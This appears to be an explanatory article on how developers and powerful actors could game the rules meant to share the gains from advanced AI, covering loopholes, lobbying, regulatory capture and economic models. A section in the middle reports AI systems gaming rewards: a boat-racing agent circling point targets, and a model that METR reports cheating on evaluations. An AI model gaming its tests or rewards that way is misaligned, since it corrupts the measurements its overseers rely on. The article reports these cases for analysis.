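# Gaming the system as a risk from advanced AI: how developers and powerful actors could use rules to divert its benefits

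## What gaming the system means in AI development

Gaming the system means using or shaping rules to gain an advantage that defeats the purpose of those rules. People use the phrase about tax planning, sport and school tests, among other things. In AI development, it covers the ways companies, investors, officials and governments might use or shape the rules around advanced AI, such as safety laws, limits on investors' returns or a company's promise to share its profits. Many of these rules exist to spread the gains from AI or to limit its harms. The worry is that those who stand to gain most are often well placed to find gaps in the rules or to help write them.

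AI benefits include income, access to the systems and a say in how people use them. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) could share one of these and hoard another. For example, it might pay everything it owes into a public fund but keep its strongest model for its own subsidiaries.

### An ordinary phrase with several technical names

The security expert Bruce Schneier gives perhaps the clearest general account in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021). He applies the word "hack" to any system of rules, including the tax code, and defines it as a clever, unintended exploitation that subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. He uses "gaming the system" as a synonym and admits that the definition is subjective. In *The Big Idea*, he defines a hack more briefly as something that a system permits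 but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted.

One area of AI research, the study of tutoring software, uses "gaming the system" as a technical term. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) dates the term to 2004 and applies it to students who get through the software by systematic guessing or by abusing the hints. The paper also cites an earlier finding that features of the interface accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as the students' own traits did. Tutoring software is very different from corporate law, but the finding is a reason not to explain gaming by bad character alone.

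Elsewhere in AI research, "gaming the system" is an ordinary phrase, and scholars study what it describes under other names. Engineers write about reward hacking and specification gaming, lawyers about regulatory arbitrage, and political scientists about regulatory capture. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) uses a similar term, "regulatory gaming", which it treats as a rational adaptation to rules rather than a pathology.

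Malte Ziewitz objects that talk of "gaming the system" assumes there are good users and bad users. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises his study of the retailer JC Penney, which The New York Times shamed in 2011 for pushing its website up Google's search rankings. Google punished the company by pushing the site back down. His objection is reasonable because Google wrote the guidelines and had its own profits to protect. Anyone who accuses a company of gaming a rule should therefore state what the rule was for and who decided its purpose.

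### One rule, gamed in three ways

Suppose a company must give away 20% of any annual profit above $100 billion. If it makes $120 billion in a year, it owes 20% of the extra $20 billion, or $4 billion.

The company could exploit the rule as written by splitting into two firms that each earn $60 billion. Neither reaches the threshold, so neither owes anything, although the same owners still hold the same $120 billion. This works only if the rule counts each firm separately. If a clause adds affiliates (firms under common control) together, they owe the $4 billion again. Without that clause, the rule has a loophole, a gap that lets someone comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. If the loophole is closed, the company may look for another, such as payments that shift profit into a country where the rule does not apply. The Belfer Center essay describes a real scheme of this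 type, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", in which technology companies used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. It cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion of US tax in 2017 by all methods.

Such conduct is called "avoision" because it falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how firms might practise it under the European Union's AI Act. A manoeuvre counts as avoision in the paper only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so a firm has reason to satisfy the Act's wording without doing the work it intends. Because the law was new, Yew and colleagues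 found little documented avoision under it and relied on older cases, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

The company could instead shape the rule while legislators are still writing it. If its lobbyists get the line raised to $120 billion, the company owes nothing and needs no clever accounting. A line at $110 billion would halve what it owes to $2 billion. Schneier says a lobbyist who plants a provision in a tax bill has hacked the legislative process rather than the tax code, since the provision does exactly what its drafter wanted.

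If the duty rests on a promise in the company's own charter and not on any law, the board could repeal it by vote, without needing a loophole or a friendly official. One proposed promise of this kind is the windfall clause, a binding pledge by an AI company to give away part of any extremely large profit. Repealing a promise is not always gaming, because circumstances change and some promises turn out to be foolish. It is suspicious when a company uses a promise to gain recruits, public trust and perhaps gentler regulation, then drops it when the time comes to keep it.

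### Lawbreaking, lobbying and honest disagreement

Gaming the system is harder to deal with than fraud because a company can publish everything it did and still owe nothing. A company that commits fraud, for example by hiding $20 billion from its auditors, has broken a rule, and investigators know what to look for.

Ordinary lobbying is not gaming either. The company might truthfully tell legislators that the tax as drafted would apply to a single year of unusually high profits but not to ten years of steady profits. Officials need that sort of information, and often only the industry has it.

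*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law that no company asked for is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for. In the classic version of capture, established firms press for heavy regulation that keeps newcomers out. The paper's wider definition also includes lobbying that leaves the rules too weak.

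The difficulty is that people disagree about what the "public interest" is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 distinct goals. Harm prevention came up in 15 of the interviews, but the experts differed on other goals, such as innovation, privacy and legal certainty. People who disagree about a rule's purpose will disagree about who has gamed it. For example, the company's split defeats the rule's purpose if legislators wanted to share out the gains from AI, but it is what they intended if they wanted to discourage giant firms and the two halves really do compete under separate owners.

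Some rule-bending does good. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes hacks as a possible source of progress, and the people who run a system sometimes adopt a useful hack as an official rule.

### Diverted, compared with what?

Whether someone diverted a benefit, and how much, depends on what the actual distribution is compared with. For gaming, the sensible comparison is the distribution that would have come about if everyone had followed the rule in line with its purpose. On that comparison, the split moves $4 billion a year from the intended recipients to the owners. Other comparisons give different results. The split company diverted nothing compared with a world that has no such rule, since it kept its own profit. If the comparison is an equal division of all income from AI, even a company that pays its $4 billion has kept far too much.

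This is easiest to apply to a broken promise, because the promise records what the company would have paid. Lobbying is the hardest case, because nobody can observe the law that legislators would have passed without it. Any estimate of what lobbying diverted therefore depends on an assumption about that law.

A company can also keep the benefits of its AI while shifting the costs to others. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* lists pushing risk onto downstream users or intermediaries among firms' predictable responses to regulation. Suppose the invented company writes its contracts so that the law holds its customers responsible for safety. It saves $1 billion on testing, but the hospitals and banks that bought its model spend $3 billion on checks and repairs. The company's accounts would show its $1 billion gain but not the $3 billion its customers lost.

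### The same gap in people and in machines

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains it with two quantities: A, which people want but cannot easily define, and B, a practical stand-in. Increasing B improves A at first, but past some point further gains in B make A worse. A common example, probably apocryphal, is a nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was based on number, then huge, useless ones when the quota switched to weight.

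Legal rules, unlike simple scores, set a limit that firms can stop just short of. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can operate. When the rule became clearer and machine-readable, the share of firms just inside the limit rose from 0.367 to 0.411. The simulation used invented costs and pay-offs, so it shows that clearer rules can lead firms to crowd near the limit, but not how often real companies do so.

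AI systems can also game the system through reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the designers wanted to reward. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of a reward or a measurement, and uses "specification gaming" more broadly for following the letter of an instruction but missing its intent.

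The problem has persisted as models have improved. In June 2026 the testing organisation METR (2026) reported a higher detected rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures. On that basis, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model completes half of tasks that take humans about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimated task length by an order of magnitude.

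*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why companies and software run into the same difficulty. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because drafters cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither side means it to apply after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. A designer who writes a reward function for an AI system faces the same limits. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to list and score in advance.

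*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares AI systems to corporations, whose reward is profit. It likens finding a loophole in the law to reward hacking, and influencing the legal process to reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that issues its reward. By that logic, a board that repeals its own promise is closer to tampering than a lobbyist is, because the lobbyist still has to persuade someone else to change the rules.

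The analogy between people and AI systems has limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people have their own interests, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer and conflicts with the designer only where the written reward departs from what the designer wanted. People also leave gaps on purpose. A company that advised on the invented profit rule might have noticed the missing affiliate clause and kept quiet, but no one negotiates a reward function with a model in that way. A model's score also doesn't establish its motive. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding their surroundings.

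A company can combine human and machine gaming by using an AI system to search for gaps in the rules. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) describes a hypothetical firm whose website learns the exact cost of treating certain customers in a certain way. Some people may call this gaming the regulatory system, while others may accept it as long as the worst treatment stays within normal business practice. The paper predicts a race to the bottom if every company can do this cheaply and no government intervenes. *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an August 2026 opinion piece from United Nations University, argues that AI agents work without pause, explore every incentive in a system and increasingly help to design the rules of markets. Both sources make arguments about what could happen and do not document firms gaming rules this way.

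### Why advanced AI could raise the stakes

The prize may be much larger. At a profit of $120 billion, the missing affiliate clause is worth $4 billion a year to the owners. At $1 trillion it is worth $180 billion, and splitting the business into ten firms with profits of $100 billion each would be enough to escape the whole amount. Legal fees grow far more slowly. Nobody knows whether profits will ever get that large, but developers may act on the belief that they will. In a mathematical model from the research organisation RAND, states weigh the perceived benefit of reaching artificial general intelligence first against the perceived dangers, and the results suggest that incentives will keep favouring speed. The model in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* likewise assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. Both models assume the size of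 the prize, so neither is evidence that it exists.

One or two developers may also pull far ahead, leaving fewer rivals to complain to regulators, expose tricks or offer customers better terms. More competition is not a simple fix because, according to the Chicago headline, it may push firms towards speed at the expense of safety.

Software companies can fix a flaw soon after someone finds it, but laws and institutions change much more slowly, according to Harvard Magazine. If legislators take five years to add the affiliate clause, the hypothetical company keeps $20 billion in the meantime and can spend some of it on computing power and on lobbying against the clause. Legislators might still recover the money with a later tax, but a lead in the most capable systems, or established control over who may use them, would be much harder to take back.

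## What economic and legal theory predicts

Long before anyone regulated AI, economists and lawyers were studying how industries influence and get round the rules that govern them. Their theories give reasons to expect some companies to win arguments over some rules, and a rough way to work out when a company would gain by getting round an existing rule. The theories can't establish what a particular AI company has done.

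### Why an industry might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He rejected the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, clearly hurt the industries they cover, but he treated these as exceptions.

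Stigler listed four things an industry might want from a government's power to compel people: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and enforced prices. He thought barriers were usually worth more than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. For example, American import quotas on oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but the refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

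Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were good. The first two results suggest pressure from interest groups, but the third also fits a sensible wish to protect bad roads. He ran a second test on licences for occupations such as barbering and law, but admitted those results were not robust.

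People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, published by the research centre named after him, lists five weaknesses in the article, the first of which is overclaiming. It is safer to read Stigler as describing a pressure on most regulation than as describing its usual outcome.

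In AI law, the pressure could come from the cost of compliance. If a law required every frontier developer to pay for safety audits costing $20 million a year, the audits would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales and 40% from one with $50 million. Other industries have seen similar effects. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies cope with safety trials far better than small ones do, and that many smaller American banks disappeared after the costly financial reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

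Stigler's third category also applies to AI. He observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage people to eat bread. Similarly, a company that sells access to a closed AI model might press for limits on models that anyone can download, and for public money to build power stations and data centres.

The same self-interest can make a company want weaker rules. Suppose the audit law costs the leading developer $50 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have taken $200 million of its profit. The leader gains $150 million from the law and has a reason to support it. If the rival can easily afford the audits, the leader loses $50 million and has a reason to oppose the law or try to weaken it. Self-interest could therefore lead the same company to ask for licences in one bill and fight legal liability in another.

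This flexibility is also a problem for the theory. If a critic can explain a strict law as a barrier to rivals and a lax law as a favor to the industry, no law could count against the theory. To test it fairly, a researcher would state in advance which companies a provision should help, then check whether those companies asked for it.

### Why the public is harder to organise

Companies often win in a democracy even though consumers and taxpayers far outnumber them. Olson (1965) offered an explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped pay for the campaign, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. That incentive is much weaker in small groups. Olson (2008) illustrates this in a later encyclopedia entry, *collective action*. If two equal firms share an interest, each gets half the benefit of its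 own lobbying, but in a group of a million, each member gets a millionth.

If five equal AI developers want an exemption from liability that is worth $1 billion to them in total, each would gain $200 million, so any one of them would be willing to pay for a $50 million campaign alone. If the exemption costs 100 million people $10 each, none of them has a reason to hire a lobbyist, and few will read the bill. ProMarket (2021) identifies this argument, which comes from Olson, as the source of Stigler's confidence that producers would win out over consumers.

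Olson cited an index of American lobbying organisations from the late 1940s in which 825 out of 1,247 represented business. Many trade associations were tiny. In the metal products industry, 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. These figures don't measure how often the organisations got their way, but they fit his claim that small groups organise more easily.

Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders can't have. The American Medical Association gave doctors help with malpractice suits and a journal that most of them read, and its political power was a by-product of these services. The public has no obvious equivalent in AI policy. But a single rich donor who cares about AI safety could fund a campaign, which would partly make up for the public's difficulty in organising.

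Olson added that an industry tends to have disproportionate power over questions that matter especially to it, but that business as a whole needn't dominate broad national questions. AI companies should therefore do best on technical provisions that few outsiders follow, such as how a law counts computing power or defines an affiliate. They should find it harder to win on copyright or jobs, where publishers and unions are already organised. Stigler's licensing data fit this pattern, since veterinarians, whose main customers were livestock farmers, got their licensing laws later in states with more livestock. By this reasoning, a law that makes banks and hospitals pay for AI safety checks will meet stronger opposition than one that leaves the risk with the general public.

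Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Stigler and Olson to argue against new laws written specially for AI. He expects large technology companies to shape such laws and then use them for protection, and he would rather leave most problems to the general law of fraud, contracts and injury. The danger he describes is real, but Olson's theory also implies that an industry organised well enough to shape a new statute is organised well enough to block one. If companies want no new law, relying on general law gives them the outcome they would have lobbied for.

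### A lobbying contest

In a simple model of political fights named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two sides spend money, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A company that spends $3 million against opponents who spend $1 million has a three-in-four chance of winning.

Suppose an AI company stands to gain $10 billion from a change in the law. The public may stand to lose just as much, but most of the people affected stay out of the fight, so the organised opponents act as if only $1 billion were at stake. Call the company's spending x and the opponents' spending y, both in billions of dollars. The company's expected gain, after its costs, is

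10 × x/(x + y) − x

and the opponents' is

1 × y/(x + y) − y.

Each side keeps spending until an extra dollar adds just one dollar of expected gain. For the company this happens when 10y/(x + y)² = 1, and for the opponents when x/(x + y)² = 1. The two fractions have the same denominator, so x = 10y. The company spends ten times as much as its opponents and wins about 91% of the time (10/11).

Putting x = 10y into the second equation gives 10y/(11y)² = 1, so y = 10/121 and x = 100/121. The opponents spend about $0.083 billion and the company spends about $0.83 billion. After paying for its campaign, the company can expect to be about $8.3 billion better off.

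If the opponents acted as if they had the full $10 billion at stake, each side would spend $2.5 billion and the company would win only half the time. The public's failure to organise therefore lets the company win more often and spend less on each attempt.

The model omits voters, evidence and the convictions of officials, and it treats a dollar from either side as equally persuasive. It also implausibly implies that a company with no opponents could be certain of winning by spending a single dollar.

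### The puzzle of low political spending

Real political spending is far smaller than models like this one suggest. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that campaign contributions were tiny next to the value of the government decisions that donors were supposedly trying to buy. AI companies' reported lobbying spending is also a small fraction of $0.83 billion.

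Campaign donations may buy little influence over policy. Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most campaign giving is a form of consumption, meaning that people donate because they enjoy taking part in politics or want to support a candidate. If legislators mostly follow their voters, their party and their own beliefs, an extra million dollars will change few of their votes, and a company would be foolish to spend hundreds of millions.

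Or perhaps influence is cheap because politicians compete to supply it. Stigler thought that a party that charged too much for favours would lose office to one that charged less, so the price would stay near the cost of running a party and well below the value of the favour. Free-riding could lower spending further, because if the $10 billion gain goes to a whole industry, each company would like the others to pay for the campaign.

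Companies may also reward legislators in ways that donation records miss. Stigler mentioned campaign work and suspected that legislators got much of their reward outside politics, for example through business for their law firms. An AI company could reward policymakers with technical advice, which may be honest and still favour the company.

Weak opposition could also explain low spending. If the opponents in the same contest act as if only $10 million were at stake, the company spends only about $10 million on its $10 billion prize and wins 99.9% of the time. We therefore can't tell from spending totals whether companies have little influence or face almost no resistance. A better test is to compare what companies asked for with what the final law contains.

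### When gaming pays

A company that loses the fight over a law can still look for a way round it. If it cares only about money, it will do so when

gain > cost of finding the loophole + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty).

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. (The Act's 7% maximum is for banned uses of AI.) For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If non-compliance would gain the firm €100 million before any fine, it would be profitable on average whenever the chance of the maximum fine is below one third.

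That calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the firm expects to pay half the maximum, non-compliance is profitable unless the chance of a fine is above two thirds. If the chance is 10%, the Commission would need a fine of €1 billion to make this firm comply, which is more than three times what the Act allows.

The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Suppose a firm that gets the maximum fine also has a one in ten chance of losing €2 billion in European sales. Getting caught would then cost €500 million on average, so non-compliance would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below one fifth. The threat of losing market access may matter most for young companies. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion faces a fine of at most €30 million, even if a few months' lead over its rivals would be worth billions.

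Using a lawful loophole carries no fine to weigh against the gain, so a gain of €100 million justifies any legal work that costs less than that. Angry customers or a change in the law could still make the loophole unprofitable.

Real companies don't care only about money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, often treat AI companies as pure profit-seekers, but they call this a worst case that they do not find plausible. They also warn that treating companies as driven by profit can become self-fulfilling. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, which gave them inside knowledge and a reason to think well of AI companies.

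Askell and colleagues are less reassuring about competition. Safety testing takes time, and a company that values being first may lose more from the delay than from releasing an unsafe product. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't reward the careful company, and harm to bystanders may cost the developer nothing unless a court or regulator steps in. These conditions increase the gain from skipping safety work and make it hard for a well-meaning company to hold back if its rivals won't. Askell and colleagues note that the pressure depends on a real advantage in moving first, which many industries lack.

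### Precise rules and broad standards

Whether a loophole is lawful depends partly on how legislators write the law. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content legislators set before people act, with standards, whose content a court or official sets afterwards when judging what happened. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret, both for the people who must obey them and for whoever decides the case. Rules suit behaviour that happens often, because legislators do the work once and everyone can use the result.

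*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats precision as separate from the choice between rules and standards, although people tend to assume that rules are precise and standards are vague. Legislators can write a crude rule or a very detailed one. Timing matters a great deal for gaming, because a company can read a rule in advance and plan around it, but has to guess how an official will later apply a standard.

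A compute threshold is a rule that applies to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Such rules can cover too much or too little, a problem Kaplow also discusses, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that model-based thresholds do both. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for the largest developers starts to cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Thresholds covered too little when developers began to produce "reasoning" models by adding a heavy stage of further training to an existing model. According to Ball, many thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. This gap arose without any gaming, but a company that wanted to escape the law could have used it.

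Ball would regulate companies instead of models, because companies change more slowly. This would deal with reasoning models, but it might again let a firm escape the rules by splitting in two, so the law would need a clause on affiliates.

A standard makes such tricks riskier because the chance of a penalty is no longer zero. If the law requires a developer to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse, a court could decide that a developer which split itself up to avoid safety tests had failed in that duty. Honest companies also face this risk, because they can't be sure what counts as reasonable until a court rules on it.

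Large companies can also influence what a standard comes to mean. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance costs, so it infers those costs from what firms do and then sets the requirement. This gives a firm that is large relative to its market a reason to act strategically. For instance, one of three frontier developers might test its models only lightly so that thorough testing looks unaffordable. A small firm has no such reason, since the regulator would barely notice it.

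The model's conclusion that rules are immune to this kind of posturing holds only once a rule exists, and Stigler's argument is largely about what happens before then. Companies facing a rule have most to gain from influencing the drafting and searching the text for gaps, while those facing a standard have more to gain from influencing what officials and courts regard as normal practice. Frontier AI has so few developers that their habits could easily become the benchmark, which weakens the case for relying on standards alone.

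### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A law can fail even if everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The developer first chooses how safe to make the model. The specialist can then make it safer, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last.

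If they split the revenue evenly and nobody regulates them, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each earns half of 0.50 and pays 0.25 squared, for a profit of 0.1875. The developer wouldn't gain by doing less. If it did nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.40. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the law forces the specialist to reach 0.40 alone. Final safety falls from 0.50, which already exceeded the requirement, to 0.40. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, while the specialist's drops to 0.04.

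If the companies split revenue evenly, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, leaving safety lower than it would be without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. The loss may be trivial. In the paper's worked example, safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

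The result depends on strong assumptions: the regulator can measure safety as a single number, nobody evades the minimum, the developer has no competitors, and buyers pay more for a safer product. If buyers can't tell how safe a product is, as Askell and colleagues expect, companies might provide very little safety without regulation, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it much. The model is better evidence that the target of a rule matters than that weak AI laws have already made anyone less safe.

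Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off. With a minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1.00, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part until the law required it.

This gives companies an innocent reason to ask for regulation, which Stigler's theory tends to obscure. A developer that calls for AI laws may want to keep out rivals, or it may want a promise that binds its business partners as well as itself. Looking at who would bear the duty under the proposed law reveals more than the call itself. In this model, a developer can profit from a low minimum safety standard that applies only to its customers, even as the final product becomes less safe.

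## What interviews, documents and spending records show about influence on AI law

Companies rarely publish what they ask legislators for in private, so researchers study their influence through interviews, news reports, written comments to regulators and records of political spending. These sources clearly show that AI companies work hard to influence the law. They provide much weaker evidence that the companies succeeded, and even weaker evidence that the public lost as a result.

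### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when no government in the US, the UK or the EU was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. They found experts through employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include people with different political views. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staffers, and most of the others were academics or worked at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. This kept companies from using the study to defend themselves, but it excluded the people who know best what the companies wanted.

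The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
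| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to the prestige or expertise of technology executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence on news coverage | 7 |

The table may have prompted some of the answers, and the channel that most experts mention needn't be the most effective one.

Companies set the agenda in several ways. They tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and they publish their own safety policies, which legislators may copy into law. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have far more information than anyone else. This fits the prediction that an industry does best on provisions that few outsiders follow. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation and technical discussion are often useful, so neither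 is a sign of capture by itself.

Academic capture can be especially hard to spot because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. The same former staffer explained that companies can simply fund researchers who already agree with them. Each paper may be sound, but policymakers hear more often from one side.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which Stigler's theory would have us look for first. One of them thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Experts were more worried about attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds. One described companies trying to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses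 that deploy them, which can leave the final product less safe.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring policy captured while legislators are still debating it. The experts' view is good evidence about early 2024, but their opinions may have changed since then.

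### Counting reports of capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles and concluded that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

The team drew 25 of the 100 articles from a pool its own experts had gathered while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The experts' articles contained 79 instances of capture, an average of 3.2 each, and the Reuters articles contained 170, an average of 2.3 each. The team found no capture in 11 of the Reuters stories.

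Two people separately read every article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that either of them thought had too little evidence. The discussion will have removed some mistakes, but the early disagreement suggests that another team using the same list could easily have reached a different total.

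How people chose the articles also strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the industry it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The experts found more of both because they had chosen articles about capture, and presumably not because companies were lobbying more in the cases they covered.

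Even a perfect count of news reports couldn't measure how far capture has gone. Suppose ten companies in one country lobby against an AI bill, newspapers report all ten campaigns, and parliament passes the bill unchanged. In a second country, one company persuades a minister to drop a similar bill and no journalist finds out. A count would give the first country ten instances and the second none, although lobbying stopped the bill only in the second. Counts also rise when journalists become more interested in a subject. The average Reuters article contained about two mechanisms in the first two periods and about three in early 2025. Companies may have had more influence, or reporters may have been paying closer attention to technology companies around the start of a new American presidency.

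Birhane and colleagues also define "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues, who require a policy outcome that harms the public. Birhane and colleagues' list includes sponsoring events, exaggerating what a product can do and complaining about unfair rules, none of which has to change any policy. Two of the most common labels were for disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them, but a company can break copyright law, for example, without influencing the people who write it.

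Birhane and colleagues accept much of this. They call their study descriptive, say it does not try to quantify the extent of capture, and do not claim that the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. Their call for emergency treatment therefore rests on their wider reading of the industry's power, not on the 249 instances. The list is still useful to anyone investigating a particular law. It also draws attention to officials, whom accounts of corporate influence sometimes treat as passive victims. In four of the ten revolving-door cases, the official held a stake in a company while in public office.

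### What companies tell regulators in writing

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. Most comments are published, so they offer a rare direct view of what companies tell regulators. Companies with deep technical knowledge might use comments for "information capture", which means gaining control of a decision by supplying so much complex information that nobody else can keep up.

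In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

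Over half of all commenters cited something from their own organisation at least once, but just 38 commenters produced 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, although the researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did. Trade associations, which speak for groups of companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Companies may therefore be leaving the legal arguments to their associations. If so, the comments under a company's own name show only part of what it tells regulators.

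The study doesn't rule out information capture. A developer can tell a regulator something that only it knows, such as the result of an internal test, without citing any source. Tran and colleagues adjusted for the length of comments and left out attached reports, so their main comparison would not detect a company that sent in far more material than its opponents. They also couldn't test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the requests have not yet led to one. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite several studies in which businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

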